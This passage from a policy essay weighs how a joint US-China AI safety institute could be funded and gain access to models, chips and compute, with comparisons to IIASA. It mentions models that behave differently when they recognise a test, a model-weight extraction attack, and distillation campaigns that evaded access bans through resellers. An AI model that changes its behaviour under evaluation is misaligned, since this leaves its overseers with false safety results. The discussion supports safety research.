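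President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The institute's director left within weeks. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to examine foreign AI systems for hidden dangers, and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. That autumn the center published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable than American models and easier to hijack.

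The government kept the institute, and much of its testing is still safety work. But the institute, which had helped lead the first joint test with other countries' institutes, was now also expected to help American companies compete, and the United States is not listed in the next two joint tests. The administration could redefine the institute's purpose without a vote because Congress had not defined it in law.

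A neutral institute with several members would be harder to redirect, because no single government could rewrite its programme. If a federal agency held the American seat, though, a new administration could tell it to use the institute to gather evidence against Chinese models, and the Chinese member could receive similar instructions about American ones. If it had its own money, a private academy would offer some protection on the American side, as one did in the 1980s.

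### Endowments, donors and long commitments

The founders of an AI institute could try to protect its income in three ways, each with a different weakness.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it does not guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | A member that stops paying | Frozen bank accounts, travel bans, fast-rising costs |
| Private funding | A government that stops paying but lets its citizens take part | Donors' interests, or a government that forbids participation |
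| Multi-year dues | Annual budget disputes | Cancellation, or a dispute at renewal |

An endowment is a fund whose investment returns pay for an institution's work. An institute that spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year would need $500 million to support an annual budget of $20 million, roughly the size of IIASA's first planned budget in today's money. Once donors or governments had paid in, no member could cut off the institute's funding by withholding dues. But China could still call its scientists home, and the United States could forbid its citizens to work there. If the host country joined sanctions, it might freeze part of the fund. The cost of testing new models could also rise much faster than the value of the investments. The founding governments may object to an endowment because, without the power to withhold dues, they would lose their easiest way of influencing the institute.

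Private funding saved the American seat in 1983, when the shortfall was small enough for a few foundations and companies to cover more than half of it. It can arrive faster than a government grant. But donors usually prefer funding a particular project to paying for running costs such as heating and salaries. In November 2026, for instance, the Minderoo Foundation gave IIASA A$9 million to start a research initiative on ending fossil fuel emissions. In AI, many of the richest potential donors own shares in the companies whose models the institute would test. Private money would also protect only the American seat, since no Chinese body could stay against its government's wishes. A partly private institute might have American philanthropists on one side and Chinese officials on the other, which would make it look less balanced to both governments.

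Multi-year dues are the most realistic choice, because governments already pay this way. NSF's five-year award means IIASA doesn't have to argue for US funding every year. But the crisis of the 1980s lasted longer than five years, and an award can expire under a hostile president. NSF could also cancel it early, as it did with more than a thousand research grants in 2025. A contract could help by requiring any member that leaves to pay dues for two more years. A government determined to leave might refuse to pay, but an academy or ministry could at least cite the rule to argue for finishing the work.

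The three methods would work better together than alone. Long-term dues could pay for the normal programme, a reserve equal to one large member's annual payment could cover a sudden exit, and private donors could help a replacement member get started. The charter should specify who may take over an empty seat, how much less than full dues the new member may pay, and for how many years. IIASA's Council had to improvise these terms in 1982, with nine months between Keyworth's letter and the National Academy's departure.

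## Access to models, chips and computers

IIASA's researchers could do most of their work with public data and an ordinary computer, but AI safety researchers need AI models, which companies guard, and advanced chips, whose sale governments control. An institute could therefore open with reliable members and money but without access to anything important to study.

### IIASA's computers and the embargo

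The United States and its allies limited sales of advanced computers to communist countries during the Cold War. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that Western governments adjusted these limits in the 1960s as economic and political conditions changed, and that Soviet technology policy changed in response. An institute with Soviet staff was an awkward case because those staff would use any computers the institute bought.

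When Philip Handler visited Moscow in May 1970, the Soviet negotiators gave him three documents, including a "Confidential Annex" for him alone. According to McDonald, the annex hinted that the Soviets might refuse to join unless the institute was exempt from the American computer embargo. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not pursue it. Gvishiani later wrote that he had wanted access to better computers, but creating the institute was evidently more important to him.

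IIASA managed with modest computing equipment. Monoskop's *IIASANET*, a wiki article based largely on the institute's own papers, mentions a PDP-11/45, a minicomputer with at most a quarter of a megabyte of memory. For bigger calculations, the staff connected to larger machines elsewhere, and by 1979 they regularly used computers in Pisa and at Vienna's Technical University.

They also tried to build a network to the East. In 1975 they began exchanging data experimentally with Moscow, Budapest and several other cities, and the next April twelve institutions agreed to take an active part. But the connections were slow, and by one report only two main dial-up lines ran from Austria to Eastern Europe. The institute could not afford better lines, and the telephone authorities had little interest in providing them. Reports of a working network stop after 1979.

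These connections may have worried American officials more than the minicomputer did, because a data line might let someone in Moscow use an IBM mainframe in Pisa, even if the embargo kept such machines out of Moscow. This could be why IIASA rearranged its international connections in the 1980s, and why the two Bell Laboratories experts who inspected the site in 1989 were specialists in computer security. American officials also clarified their re-export limits, which restricted where IIASA could send American equipment once it was in Austria.

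None of this did much harm to the research. Officials could run the acid rain model themselves, and Keepin reproduced some of the energy study's results with simple arithmetic. Missing data, such as figures Moscow had never published, was often a bigger problem than slow computers.

### Three levels of access to a model

The simplest way to study an AI model is through an interface that sends researchers' text to the developer's computers and returns the model's answers. Researchers can measure how often the model helps with a crime, or whether an agent carries out a harmful task. But they cannot see why the model answered as it did, and a good result may only mean that it recognised the test. The developer can also change the model or its filters between tests.

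This level exposes the model's answers, which are useful to a competitor. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues considerably improved an open model's mathematics by training it on only 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. Limiting the number of questions therefore gives only partial protection.

Some interfaces reveal more by returning numerical scores for the possible next words. A model calculates tens of thousands of these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. With enough sets of scores, someone can use linear algebra to find the length of that list, and then reconstruct the model's last layer up to a change of coordinates. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models in 2024 for less than $20. They recovered only that layer, so they were far from copying either model.

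A second level of access lets researchers read a model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these for two sets of texts, such as obvious safety tests and ordinary requests, and look for a pattern that separates them. They can then use the pattern to classify new texts. They can also suppress it while the model is running, which they couldn't do just by asking the model questions. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with patterns linked to recognising a test, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

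Researchers usually read a model's internal activity on a computer they control, so they need its weights (trained parameters). Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. A developer could instead run the researchers' code on its own machines and send back the results. That would protect the weights but could still reveal design details, such as the number and size of the layers.

The third level is retraining. Researchers can use it to test whether a few harmful examples can undo a model's safeguards or bring out an ability that ordinary questions missed. They also need it to create the deliberately faulty models that American and Chinese teams could exchange. Retraining on the institute's own computers requires the weights, and it can produce a new model without safeguards, which a dishonest partner could take home. Some companies let customers retrain a model through an interface,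 which keeps the weights private but limits customers to the changes the company allows.

Even someone with a model's weights might not be able to trace a fault to its source. That often requires the training data and records of the training process, from which a competitor could learn how the model works and how to build the next one.

### Export controls on both sides

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train advanced models. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with the H800, which met the rules because it transferred data between chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which the United States also restricted in October 2023. The controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although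 Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap.

A neutral host could probably buy American chips for an institute, but Chinese researchers might not be allowed to use them. The United States already limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, and officials might see an institute with a Chinese member and Chinese funding as a similar arrangement. The founders would need a written American decision naming the institute, its computers and who may use them. The Soviets hinted at something similar in 1970. IIASA managed without it, but an AI institute would find that harder.

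China is creating its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. Certain AI chip designs would be restricted. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft was published.

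According to the commerce ministry, foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but the rules would apply to a company that wanted to install it on computers abroad. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. A neutral institute in Switzerland could therefore query a closed Chinese model remotely and study an open one in full. It might need a licence to install the closed model on its own machines, and it could not expect to get one for a model in the prohibited group.

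The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. AI safety researchers share that concern, so the ministry could reasonably make an exception for their work. However, Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the list would also keep China's newest technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. An official with that aim might see an institute abroad as another way for those technologies to leak.

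The draft did not end the safety talks. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), it appeared while the two governments were making progress on their dialogue and on a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Controls on both sides could even make a bargain possible. The United States could license a fixed number of chips for the institute, and China could license the installation of certain Chinese models on them. The Soviet Union had no comparable restriction to trade away in 1970. But each government would have to believe that what it received was worth what it gave up, and American officials are unlikely to highly value Chinese models that they think are partly copies of American ones.

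### The copying dispute

On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around the developers' ban on access from China, and spread their requests over many routes so that no single developer or cloud provider would notice the pattern.

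China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charge was groundless and had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called such distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power and data. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also said it was willing to hold professional discussions.

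The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and object mainly to disguised access that breaks the developers' terms. The ministry's reply does not address the resellers. Distilling a Chinese open model under a licence that permits it is different from hiding one's identity to reach a closed model.

But some details of the advisory are questionable. It dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet its list of source models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek continued to update V3 later that year, so the mistake may be only in the dates. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. These problems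 do not refute the main charge, but a Chinese official would have good reason to point them out.

The dispute would affect an institute even if its staff never copied anything, because a large safety test can look like distillation. A test that gave an agent 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 200 million tokens, and five such tests would produce a billion. The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, as an institute's account probably would in its first week.

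They also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. If a company mistook the institute for a copier, the researchers could unknowingly publish a false safety score. The institute would need registered accounts and a written promise from each company not to alter its answers. In return, it could agree to delete the answers after a fixed period and let an auditor check that nobody had used them to train another model.

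### What open-weight models allow

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. The institute could download a model once and study it at all three levels without asking its developer for anything. Chinese and American researchers could run the same experiment on identical copies, and a laboratory in a third country could check their work. These models would suit research on detecting deception, strengthening safeguards and comparing the two countries' tests.

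The main drawback of relying on open-weight models is delay, since the best ones trail the best closed models by some months. This delay matters little for a general method of reading a model's internal activity, which researchers can develop on an older model and later try on a newer one. It matters much more when models gain a new ability to attack computer networks, because criminals might already have used it by the time the institute had a model capable enough to study.

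Researchers who study open weights on their own computers also cannot judge the protections around the closed models that most people use. A company that sells access to a closed model can filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so researchers may be unable to find the source of a fault. Apertus, the Swiss model, is a useful exception because its makers published their methods and documented the data, but it is well behind the leading models.

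The supply of open Chinese models could also shrink. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. For now, the rules seem to allow open release. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. An institute could keep its own copy of every important open model, which would preserve its existing experiments but would not help it study later models.

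### Working inside the companies

Outside researchers can study the newest closed models at the companies that developed them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

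OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined set of work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could allow research that isn't possible through interfaces or with open models. Depending on the agreement, examiners may be able to study a model before its release, compare several versions, or trace a fault through the company's records. They can also ask the engineers what happened, which may save weeks of guessing.

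This arrangement would not allow joint research as IIASA practised it. An American company that believes Chinese competitors have been copying its models will not give someone nominated by a Chinese academy the same access as an employee, and export rules might forbid it anyway. Chinese companies would probably be just as reluctant to admit Americans. Because the companies would control confidential details, outsiders would also find it hard to repeat an experiment, so readers would have to rely on the examiners' judgement.

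A neutral institute could still connect American and Chinese examiners. Its staff would develop a test together on open models, and the examiners would then use it inside their own countries' companies and report their results in the same form. Bank supervisors already work similarly. Each country examines its own banks, while a committee in Basel, to which both the United States and China belong, sets common standards.

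The weak point is that each side may distrust the other's examiners. METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but a Chinese organisation might not be free to publish a damaging report on a company its government wants to promote. Americans would doubt its report on such a company even if it was accurate, and Beijing might suspect that American examiners were hiding a model's dangerous military ability. The institute could reduce these doubts by first having both sides test the same open model and comparing their scores.

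The institute could also write a test for a company to run itself, without admitting visitors. However, the company would see the questions and could train its next model to answer them well. Writing new questions for each round would solve this, but it takes specialists' time, and the questions in biological tests may be sensitive.

### Public computers and the cost of using them

The institute could run open models on a public supercomputer, so it would not have to depend on a technology company or build its own data centre. Switzerland's Alps machine has about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips. It would be suitable for studying the internal activity of open models, running retraining experiments, and training medium-sized models with known faults.

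DeepSeek's technical report on V3 makes it possible to estimate how much computing this work requires. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes and a standard server holds eight chips, or 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs two servers, or sixteen chips. DeepSeek valued a chip at $2 an hour, and its main training used 180,000 chip-hours for every trillion tokens of text. Retraining on 100 billion tokens, far more than many safety experiments need, should take about 18,000 chip-hours and cost about $36,000.

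Suppose the institute keeps ten copies of V3 running all year and carries out fifty retraining runs of that size.

| Work in one year | Calculation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model and reading its activity | 10 copies × 16 chips × 8,760 hours | 1,401,600 | $2.8 million |
| Retraining | 50 runs × 18,000 chip-hours | 900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Total | | 2,301,600 | $4.6 million |

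The total is less than the $6 million it might cost to top up the salaries of twenty American researchers, and less than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that the company allegedly copied. Their objection does not affect this estimate, which uses only DeepSeek's chip-hours and rental price.

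The estimate is probably low for an institute opening now. Newer open models tend to be larger, rental prices change, and a new team would waste more chip time than DeepSeek's engineers did. If these factors tripled the cost, it would be about $14 million a year, roughly two-thirds of IIASA's first planned budget in today's money. That would be a serious expense, but several governments could share it.

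The original 2.3 million chip-hours would use about 2.5 per cent of Alps's annual capacity, if its chips worked at the same speed as DeepSeek's. The Swiss could donate that much without seriously disrupting their own research. But Alps belongs to a computing centre run by ETH Zurich, so the university's screening of Chinese applicants might also apply to the institute's staff. The founders would have to settle this with the Swiss government as well as Washington.

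A public machine would not give the institute access to closed models, because their owners are unlikely to put the weights on a computer that thousands of scientists share. The Swiss consultation also found a shortage of computing certified for private work. The institute could instead buy a small, separate cluster and let security experts from both countries inspect it, as the Bell Laboratories experts inspected IIASA. Even then, a company might lend only an older model, whose theft would do less damage.

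Relying on public computing also rules out building a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, more than half of what Alps can provide in a year, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.
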